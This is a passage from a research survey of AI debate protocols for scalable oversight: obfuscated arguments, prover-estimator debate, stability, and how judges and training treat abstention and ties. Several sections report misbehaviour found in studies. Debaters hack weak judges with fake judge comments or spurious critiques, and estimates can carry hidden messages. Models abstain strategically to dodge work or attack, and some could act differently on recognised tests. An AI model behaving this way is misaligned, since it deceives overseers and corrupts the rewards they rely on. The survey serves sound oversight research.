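The last case is a sensible way to treat abstention. A debater may say that it doesn't know whether a claim is true, but it can't then use the claim as support. An honest debater loses little by this. (Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers let them go back and replay a debate when an answer surprised the other side. They also proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.)

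Cross-examination doesn't help against a well-made obfuscated argument, though, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to be evasive. Every claim in the factoring example is precise, and the debater can repeat each one word for word to any number of questioners.

A debater can also avoid defeat by dragging things out. When the system chose at random which side picked the next branch, the dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to charge a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. If neither side will pay, the debate ends. If one will, it chooses, and if both will, the system picks one of them at random. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless. (How a judge should treat an undecided debate is a separate question.)

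Suppose a debater loses 2 points for each choice it makes and gains 100 for exposing an error. If it knows where the error is, it can make ten choices and still come out 80 points ahead. If it has to guess between two branches each time, it loses the same 20 points for a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning, which is worth about 0.1 points, so it would do better to stop. But a debater attacking a sound argument would stop too, since it has no error to find. The scoring makes debaters reveal whether they know where the error is, so it can't distinguish "there is an error but I can't find it" from "there is no error".

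### Who should be saying "I don't know"?

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) attributes the problem to the dishonest debater. Its mathematical model of debate allows "yes", "no" and "I don't know" as replies to a sub-question. In the factoring example, neither debater knows whether a given range contains a factor, so the truthful reply for both is "I don't know". The dishonest debater breaks the rules by answering "no" anyway, and the honest debater struggles to prove that its opponent is only pretending to know.

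In one proposed test, the honest debater asks a question it already knows the answer to. It chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The copy can't factor the product, but the honest debater knows the factors and can expose a false "no".

A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against the opponent's confidence in the original debate only if the two problems were similarly hard, and nobody had found a useful way to formalise that similarity. The planted question also has to look like the original, or the copy may notice the difference. For some problems, including some built on cryptographic hash functions, making up a question together with its answer is infeasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since taken a different approach, prover-estimator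 debate, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims.

### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no opponent trying to hide an error, but it can run into the same difficulty. In a comment on *Debate update*, Barnes described amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a way of splitting the question that includes sub-questions the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano's worry about debate applies here too, because one can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of sub-questions.

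Whether the model, X, can solve this by replying "unknown" depends on how finely H, the person who splits the question, has split it. Suppose H wants to know whether a large number is prime. H divides the possible values of the number's smallest factor into two equally likely ranges and asks X whether each range is free of that factor. X has only 50% confidence in either answer, so it should abstain, which makes the root answer "unknown" and prevents a false one.

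If H uses 1,000 equally likely ranges instead, "yes, this range is free of it" is 99.9% likely to be right for each one. If X abstains only below 99% confidence, it will say "yes" every time. It will be right about 999 ranges, but H will combine the replies and wrongly conclude that the number is prime. X's confidence in each reply was accurate, so it has no bad habit to correct. Requiring 99.95% confidence would make X abstain on every range, but it would also stop a sound computation whose steps X rated at 99.9%.

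Even when X does abstain, a bare "unknown" only stops the computation. If X adds that it has no feasible way to search the range, H also learns that the split was bad and can try a primality test instead. The earlier check, which compares a direct answer with the decomposed one, would help even if X never abstains. X could run the primality test and answer "composite" while the tree gives "prime", although H still wouldn't know which of the 1,000 replies is wrong.

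## Can a debater answer with probabilities instead of "unknown"?

In prover-estimator debate, one debater only gives probabilities, so it never has to find the false step in an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol in 2025 to deal with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

The prover answers the root question and defends its answer, while the estimator says how likely each claim is to be true. Leaving out some details, a debate goes like this:

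1. The prover answers the root question, and the estimator gives a probability for the root claim.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, assuming particular answers to the earlier ones.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, about right or too low.
5. The prover splits that sub-claim, the estimator rates the new parts, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.
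6. A human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

The prover earns most of its possible reward by catching errors in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the estimator rates a claim 80% likely and the prover says this is too low. The prover then splits the claim, and the estimator's ratings for the parts imply some probability for the whole. If they imply 95%, the estimator has contradicted itself in the direction the prover predicted, and the prover gains an average of 0.15 times the stake for that round. If they imply 70%, the prover loses 0.10 times the stake. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of the implied probability. Writing p for the estimator's probability, the rule is:

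- reward = stake × s × (outcome − p)

The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. Before the last round, a computer uses the estimator's ratings to draw a random answer to each part, then combines the answers. The value of s is +1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

"About right" therefore earns the prover nothing regardless of the outcome, so it works as an abstention. The reply doesn't show whether the prover agrees with the estimate or has no idea which way it is wrong.

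### One false claim in ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to attack one of the ten and would usually pick a true one. Here the estimator can rate each one 10% likely to be false.

If the prover pursues one of these sub-claims and the judge then settles it, the prover's average gain depends on the estimator's rating as follows (as a share of the stake):

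| Estimator's rating | Prover says "too low" | "About right" | "Too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 99% | −0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |

In the first row, "too low" gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The other rows show what happens if the estimator hedges by answering 50% or exaggerates its confidence. Like the logarithmic rule in the previous section, this scoring discourages both, but only if an opponent notices them.

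The prover could hide the error again by splitting the chosen sub-claim into ten more. The estimator would then rate each new part 99% likely to be true, and would be off by only one percentage point on most of them.

The ratings also have to be consistent with each other, so they are conditional, like the honest debater's in the factoring example. If the main claim needs all ten sub-claims and the estimator rated each at 90% independently, its ratings would imply a 35% chance that the main claim is true when it should have rated that claim at 0%, and the prover could exploit the difference.

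All this assumes that the prover doesn't know where the error is either. A prover that knew could pursue the false sub-claim, say "too high" and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol. Irving replied that the two debaters must be similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. He expects a much stronger prover to have arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

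### Why the stakes grow

So far the prover has been the dishonest side, but the estimator can lie too. Suppose the prover correctly claims that the supplier is solvent and the estimator rates this at 10%. The estimator can avoid contradicting itself by rating the parts of the claim so that those ratings also imply 10%. But then at least one of those ratings is wrong, and the prover can continue the debate on that part. Eventually either the estimator gives nearly accurate ratings, which contradict its earlier ones, or the debate reaches the judge.

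The honest prover may lose something in every round before it catches the estimator, so each round has a much larger stake than the one before. The stake grows by a factor of 4 / (ε(1 − ρ)), where ε is the size of error the protocol tolerates and ρ measures how strongly small errors affect a conclusion. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it grows 80-fold each round. When the honest prover catches the estimator, it gains at least 5% of that round's stake on average, while all the earlier stakes together come to less than 1.3% of that round's stake.

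When both debaters are honest and well informed, the estimator's probabilities are accurate from the start, so the prover has no errors to point out and abstains by saying "about right" in every round. It still receives a small starting reward, which depends on how strongly the estimator's first probability favours its answer.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns a question of length n, where a full argument that a human could check would take up to about n^c steps. V is the prover's total reward, and the last round has a stake of 1. There are two guarantees:

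- Completeness: if the prover can answer every sub-claim in a stable split, it can be honest and earn an expected reward E[V] ≥ (1 − ε)/n, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that holds its average reward to E[V] ≤ P(correct)/n + η. P(correct) is the share of root questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a small margin.

An honest prover can therefore earn about 1/n, while one that answers 60% of questions correctly gets at most about 0.6/n. This gap shows only if η is much smaller than 1/n.

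A second theorem describes where training should end up if the prover chooses its strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. If nearly all questions have stable splits that the prover can answer, the prover's root answers are correct more than 1 − 4ε of the time, or above 96% if ε is 1%. Both this result and the soundness guarantee are averages over many questions, so neither ensures a correct result on any particular one.

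The honest prover needs only the ability to answer its own sub-claims, and it is safe even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. It may consult the prover's strategy as a subroutine, and its size grows in proportion to:

- q × 2^(2q) × n × d² / η²

Here q is the number of sub-claims per split and d is the number of rounds. Every extra sub-claim multiplies the middle factor by four. That factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and about a trillion for the 20 loans in the earlier example, so the protocol needs splits with few sub-claims.

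Even the splits in the theorem are far too wide for practical use. Their width grows like (8/ε)^c, which is 6,400 for ε = 0.1 and c = 2 before any constant factors, and 2^12,800 has more than 3,800 digits. The theorem shows how the work grows as questions get longer and shouldn't be used to estimate how much work a particular question would take. Since η has to shrink along with 1/n, the estimator's work grows roughly as n³, which is less than the work of checking the whole argument only if c is above 3.

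The proof shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one. It starts with equal probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could tell the difference between the true answers and answers sampled from those probabilities. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure on a hard problem. Training would have to find the estimator instead.

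### Stability

The completeness guarantee applies only to stable arguments. A split is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every sub-claim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so errors shrink on the way up the tree. The theorem uses ρ = ½.

The following table shows what happens when every sub-claim is true but the estimator is slightly unsure of each, treating them as independent:

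| How the conclusion depends on the sub-claims | Rating of each sub-claim | Implied rating of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 must be true | 97% | 4.8% |
| All three must be true | 90% | 72.9% |
| At least two of three must be true | 90% | 97.2% |
| All three conditions must hold, each decided by a majority of five sources | 90% | 97.5% |

In the first row, the estimator is wrong by only 3 points about each sub-claim but by 95 points about the conclusion. An honest prover with a correct argument of this kind loses nearly all of its starting reward and can recover little of it. With ε at 5%, the honest strategy in the proof treats a rating of 97% as "about right" and earns nothing from it. The prover could instead say "too low" and gain 3% of the stake. But if it has to split that sub-claim into another 100 parts, the estimator can rate each part at 99.97%, which is consistent with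 97% for the whole. That leaves an error of only 0.03 points per part, so a correct prover earns almost nothing in a deep tree of this kind.

The second row is the supplier check, which has only three conditions. A 10-point error about each still becomes a 27-point error about the conclusion, so the check as the buyer framed it is unstable. Scientists use a similar test when they combine many studies, leaving out one at a time to see whether the overall result depends too much on any single study.

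Soundness doesn't depend on stability, because a suitable estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward however delicate a split the prover chooses. If honest provers have no stable arguments for some kind of question, their rewards fall below the level the theorem guarantees, so whoever runs the training can see that it failed. The protocol is useless for those questions, but it doesn't reward false answers.

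### Independent evidence

In the last row of the table, the buyer makes the supplier check stable by consulting five sources for each condition instead of one and taking the majority view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of voting can make any suitable argument stable. They use a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Their proof requires each piece of evidence to be very likely right whatever the other pieces show. Less reliable evidence would also work if there were more of it.

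With voting, though, the debaters argue about what most of the evidence shows, and soundness protects only the answer to that question. Suppose five auditors all copied their figures from the same faulty spreadsheet. A debate could correctly establish that most audits call the supplier solvent when the supplier is insolvent. The buyer would then get a false answer, whereas an unstable argument would only leave them without a useful one. The independence of the audits therefore matters for safety.

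Copied sources, like voters who always give the same reply, are together no more reliable than one, however many the buyer consults. An unreviewed 2026 note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that checking the sources one at a time would not reveal the copying, because it doesn't change any one source's error rate. The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates, but acknowledges that a patient prover could behave well until it had built up a good record.

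Asking the judge more questions of the same kind can't establish independence either, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Establishing it requires knowing where the evidence came from. The judge's own errors can also be correlated. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replied that debate is a quick way of estimating the result of a much larger process of human judgement, so it won't help if a shared bias spoils that process. Some protocols may tolerate particular kinds of bias, but he called this a big issue that needs more work.

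### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes called the technical work impressive but wrote under the post that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading" and believed the authors were going to change it in a second version. The title seems not to have changed, since Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) still cite the original in *How to Avoid Debate*.

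Jacob Pfau, who is not one of the paper's authors, asked why she thought so. Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also rules out many honest ones. She wants a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

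Prover-estimator debate does this only for honest arguments that are stable. Barnes reads the definition of stability as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The honest debater's case in the factoring example depends on a proof of this kind.

She sees two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, somebody might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters could tell which branch would contain an error. Debaters who understand the relevant mathematics can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, even if the full proof is long and delicate.

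Irving agreed, and added that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to contain obfuscated arguments. In another reply, he said that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that the prover must know the answers to its own sub-claims. Barnes's objection fairly describes what the theorem does, and the post itself had said that the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

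### Objecting that an argument is too delicate

A later protocol by Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues handles the same class of stable problems without requiring any probabilities. If the second debater, Bob, shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the first debater, Alice, loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on it.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has a 26% chance of picking one of those, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to make the claim false, and Bob's chance of finding that error is 2%.

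The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written F here. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. F is the smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims under this rule. If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to the weights that achieve this minimum, he finds an error with probability at least 1/F whenever Alice's conclusion is false. F is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first version of the example and 50 in the second. When q claims must all be true, F is q.

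Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false root claim is at least 1/F^d. With F = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Checking every branch would take about 970,000 human judgements.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee covers each question separately. Bob can also follow the same procedure against any opponent, so nobody has to train an estimator for a particular prover.

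In the earlier case of ten sub-claims with one unknown error, F is 10. If the rules allow an F of at most 4, Bob wins by pointing out that a single mistake would make the argument fail. He doesn't have to find the mistake or even know that there is one. But he would also win by making the same objection to an honest argument with ten necessary steps.

Li and colleagues prove that if a protocol can only put questions to the judge and can't inspect how the judge reaches an answer, the number of questions must grow in proportion to F^d when every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least F. This holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. The result strengthens Barnes's case because it shows that better debate rules of the same kind could not solve the problem of delicate arguments.

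The condition also applies when there is no second debater. Chen and colleagues study a single AI system that proves its answer to a much weaker checker. One of their methods works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. They cite a proof that no such method works for all computations, because when the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, but it is again unclear whether those people make independent mistakes.

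### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Copies of a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, played both roles, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the judge's answers and the prover to earn rewards, updating the prover less often.

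Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator rated the claims close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the full text. The prover's sub-claims also drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

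Before training, the estimator did not give a valid probability in a few debates. These debates had nothing to score but showed an average squared error of zero, which made the estimator look more accurate than it was.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will find the intended behaviour. They believe the small size of the models doesn't fully explain their results, but their experiment can't establish that. The models struggled to write relevant sub-claims at all, the trees were shallow, and none of the tests involved deliberately hidden errors. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the protocol, but there is still no evidence that it resists obfuscated arguments in practice.

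### What a probability leaves out

A probability is more useful than a bare "unknown" because the overseer can combine it with other probabilities, an opponent can challenge it, and the score can reflect how far off it was. An estimator that knows one of ten sub-claims is false, but not which one, can convey much of this by rating each 90% likely to be true. Answering "unknown" ten times would leave that information out.

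A probability alone doesn't show why a debater is uncertain. A debater might answer 50% because two audits conflict, which Belnap would label "both", or because the court records are closed, which he would label "neither". A debater can also give a rating near 50% when the text contains the answer, as the estimator in the sample debate did.

A 50% rating based on no evidence also depends on how the question is asked. Suppose three courts could hear a case against the supplier. An estimator that gives 50% to "no lawsuits" in each court implies a 12.5% chance that the supplier has none anywhere. If it had also rated the whole claim at 50%, the prover could catch the contradiction, since a consistent estimator would rate each court at about 79%. The protocol can therefore force the estimator to be consistent, but its ratings may still be arbitrary.

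Precise probabilities can also carry hidden messages. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies an earlier protocol in which one debater gives a probability for each step of a computation and the other may dispute it. The judge has to accept small inaccuracies, and in a typical setting an estimate can be off by about one part in 600 without penalty. A debater can use this leeway to pass on information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Answering "unknown" leaves much less room for this.

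Attaching a reason to a probability would help, as it does with a bare "unknown", but prover-estimator debate doesn't reward the estimator for giving one. The protocol also assumes the judge can settle the last claim with a yes or no. If that claim is about the contents of the closed register, the judge can only guess, and the estimator gets its best score by predicting the guess.

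## How should judging and training treat an undecided debate?

Suppose Alice and Bob have debated whether the supplier is solvent. Alice relied on the favourable audit and Bob on the unfavourable one, and the judge still can't tell who is right. In training, whatever the judge says next becomes the debaters' reward. The table compares four rules for this situation, with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss:

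| Rule | What an unsure judge does | Alice | Bob | Bob's gain from confusing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks a side at random | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.3 |
| Probability | Gives each side 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Permitted tie | Declares a tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Burden of proof on Alice | Rules against Alice | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last column assumes that Bob is losing. He would get 0.2 on average in a clear debate, but he can muddle the debate until the judge is unsure.

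When ties are allowed, a losing debater can gain by keeping the judge unsure. People often object to ties for this reason, but the debater gains just as much under a forced choice if an unsure judge picks at random. Real judges don't pick at random, though. If an unsure judge sides with the longer argument 70% of the time, a forced choice gives the longer argument an expected reward of 0.7, and the debaters learn to write more. If the judge reports a probability instead, debaters gain from every small shift in the judge's confidence, whereas a forced choice mostly rewards them for getting it past 50%.

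If a tie earned each debater 0.2, Bob would no longer gain by confusing the judge, but two honest debaters with an unanswerable question would also get only 0.2, so both would prefer to push the judge to guess. If a tie earned each debater more than 0.5, two copies of the same model would do best by drawing every debate.

Putting the burden of proof on Alice encourages her to claim only what she can prove, but it also gives Bob a strong incentive to create confusion. If a buyer would lose most by trusting an insolvent supplier, the buyer should still put the burden on the side arguing "solvent", because at worst Bob's tricks would then make the buyer miss a good contract.

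### When the judge must choose

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer solves a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and defends its solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge must label the solution correct or incorrect, and that label could later be used as a training reward. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures the labels by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The critic changed this average as follows:

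| Debater and judge | Task | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are within the noise. In those pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. In the other three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that its faulty reasoning works, while rejecting a correct one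 only withholds a reward.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add a maths setting and say that debate helps when the judge's capability is above a threshold. The original study did not test abstention. Every task had a checkable answer, the judge had no "unsure" verdict, and no model was trained on the labels.

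### What debaters learn from a forced choice

Training is a harder test because the debaters adapt to whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play both Alice, who solves a maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward.) A weaker model that didn't change during training voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

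Each vote was a forced choice, but the average can reflect the judge's uncertainty. If the judge is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote gives a reward of 0 or 1, while averaging eight independent votes usually gives a reward between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects all eight.

In the baseline, Alice faced the judge without a critic and learned to hack it, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

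With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when she trained directly on the answer key. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because nobody would know when to stop training without an answer key.

Bob can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They contrast their results with another 2026 experiment on easier maths problems, in which critics learned to win with spurious objections while the proposer's accuracy rose. A rise in accuracy is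 therefore weak evidence that the judge's verdicts are sound.

Bob also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem's numbers could be complex. These objections sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Averaging the votes therefore gave him partial credit for creating doubt, where a majority verdict would usually have given him none.

### When the judge may stay unsure

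The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gave probabilities instead of picking a winner. The questions were about stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. After each round, the judge updated its probabilities and decided whether to continue. Its final score was:

- log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge at 50% scores −1. A well-calibrated judge at 63% scores about −0.95 on average. Starting from 50%, another round is therefore worth requesting only if it is likely to raise the judge's confidence in one side to at least about 63%.

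Judges favoured the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The probabilities they gave were fairly accurate overall but too high when they were very confident. In a third of their mistakes, judges ended the debate too soon, either after one round or right after changing their minds.

Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's side, so two evenly matched debaters would do better on average by leaving the judge undecided. At 50%, each debater gets −1. At 90% to 10%, the winner gets −0.15 and the loser −3.32, an average of −1.74. A debater should prefer a clear result only if it has more than about a 73% chance of bringing the judge to 90% instead of 10%. Scoring debaters by the probability itself, as in the first table, removes this incentive to leave the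 judge undecided.

All these questions had known answers, so the experiment did not test how judges respond when nobody can know.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. It collects about 900 questions that people disagree on or that nobody has settled, from moral dilemmas to whether parallel universes exist. Each has two defensible answers. Five models answered the questions directly, judged short essays for each side, and judged three-round debates between two copies of themselves. In every role, the models could choose a neutral answer or a tie.

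The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but tended to take sides as judges and debaters. Judges of debates also tended to keep the view they had started with, whatever the debaters said. This agrees with *Thumb on the scale*, in which AI judges never used the "not sure" option. Allowing a tie therefore doesn't ensure that judges will declare one.

Preferring one essay isn't always a mistake. Judges were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one essay can be better on these even if the question is open. Many of the questions also concern values or tastes, which are different from missing court records. The study tested a form of abstention, but it didn't reward or train anyone for reaching a tie.

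Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary training runs. They report only that these runs did no better than the baseline without a critic, and give no figures. This result is a reason for caution about draws, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the draws themselves, the reward for them, or something else.

### When an unproved claim loses

The main experiments by Kenton and colleagues also place a burden of proof on Alice. She may use standard undergraduate mathematics without proving it, but she must fully prove any more advanced result she relies on, such as a theorem from a research paper. If she doesn't, the judge must mark her solution incorrect, even if her final answer is right.

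The rule covers cases that are undecided because the judge can't look anything up, and so can't tell a real but obscure theorem from an invented one. Accepting such citations would reward Alice for inventing them, but rejecting them means a correct solution based on a real theorem sometimes loses. In the supplier debate, Alice would lose if her case rested on a confidential report she couldn't produce.

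The judge decides which results count as advanced, so Alice can't always predict whether it will accept a citation. Because the rule applied with or without a critic, the experiment doesn't show how much difference the rule made.

The experiment also did not test abstention by Alice. She was told that every problem was solvable and that she must give an answer, and she received a negative reward if she gave none. She would have received a lower reward for honestly saying she couldn't solve a problem than for making a wild guess.

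### When the debaters agree first

If the judge can't decide between two experts, it could ask them to settle the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two models had given different answers, exactly one of them right. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the crux, the specific point where their arguments diverged. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. In the comparison debate, neither model could change its answer.

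| Method | Right on average |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two experts who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger expert | 64.6% |

The protocol did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and dataset. But debate was no better than picking one of the two answers at random, and trusting the stronger model in each pair would have beaten both methods, based on each model's published accuracy and assuming the overseer knows which is stronger. Results varied by pair. The protocol beat the stronger model alone with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% to 64.9%) but fell well short of it with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% to 64.4%).

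The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Given the overall accuracy, the experts must have agreed on the wrong answer in roughly a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

An overseer who abstained only when disagreement remained at the end would have abstained on about a dozen questions. The initial disagreement was a much better warning, but discussion removed it, as in Shu's panel of judges. The experts' stated confidence wouldn't have helped much either, because GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking usually reported high confidence when they gave up a right answer or stuck to a wrong one.

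The judge always had to answer, so the study did not test abstention. It also involved no training. The protocol relies on the experts being honest, because a dishonest expert would never concede.

### Abstention as a strategy

A debater may say "nobody can know" because that is true or because it is losing. Suppose Bob expects to score 0.2 if he keeps arguing, and the judge declares a tie, worth 0.5, whenever a debater claims that the question is undecidable. Bob then does better by making the claim. Irving and colleagues require a debater to justify its ignorance, which puts a burden of proof on this claim. If Bob gets 0.5 when his claim survives Alice's challenge and 0 when it doesn't, the claim is worth making only if it has more than a 40% chance of surviving.

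Untrained models may rarely try this, since they tend to expect to win. Training could change that if draws pay well enough.

An answerer can also abstain to avoid long reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns -1 and an abstention earns 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward for answering is 0.2. If the reward also deducts 0.25 for the long reasoning the answer needs, the expected reward falls to -0.05, so the model scores better by answering "unknown" immediately. The abstention would look like ignorance even though the model could have worked out the answer.

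Debaters can also abstain to avoid exposing themselves to attack. Evasive human debaters discovered that an opponent can't attack a claim nobody has made. If Alice says she doesn't know whether the supplier is solvent, Bob has no error to find.

Something similar happened in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues. Alice sometimes declared a problem flawed, although every problem had a solution. When there was no critic, this was one of the tricks associated with high rewards for wrong answers. Alice still did it occasionally when Bob, the critic, was there to object.

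Debaters can also have a reason not to abstain when they should. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Another told him, if he found no error, not to concede, since he might have missed one, but to point the judge to the part that most needed checking. The second version has Bob say roughly what an honest debater can say about an obfuscated argument.

The wording of Bob's instructions made no lasting difference. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, whatever the wording. He earned the points Alice didn't, so he lost points by conceding to her. In a separate test, with rewards based on the answer key, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, so his objections to correct solutions probably didn't come from ignorance alone.

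One remedy is to check abstentions on questions with known answers, asking each question many times to see whether the model can answer it. A model that answers "unknown" in training but gives the right answer in 40% of repeated samples has some ability to answer the question, though its uncertainty may be justified. This test requires an answer key, and a model that recognised test questions could behave differently on others.

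### Training with three outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to abstain by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, under the threshold rule from the section on measured accuracy, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Suppose eight samples contain three correct answers, four wrong ones and one abstention. The average is −1/8, so the abstention scores slightly above it and becomes more likely. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is positive and the abstention becomes less likely. If the scoring has only two outcomes, an abstention scores −1 like a wrong answer, so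 training never favours "I don't know" over a made-up answer.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with documents from a search to help it:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Two outcomes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three outcomes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

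Three-outcome training more than halved the errors and raised overall accuracy, but coverage fell from 92% to 76%. Two-outcome training produced slightly more correct answers. However, its extra answers, about 24% of all questions, were only 16% accurate, so few overseers would want them.

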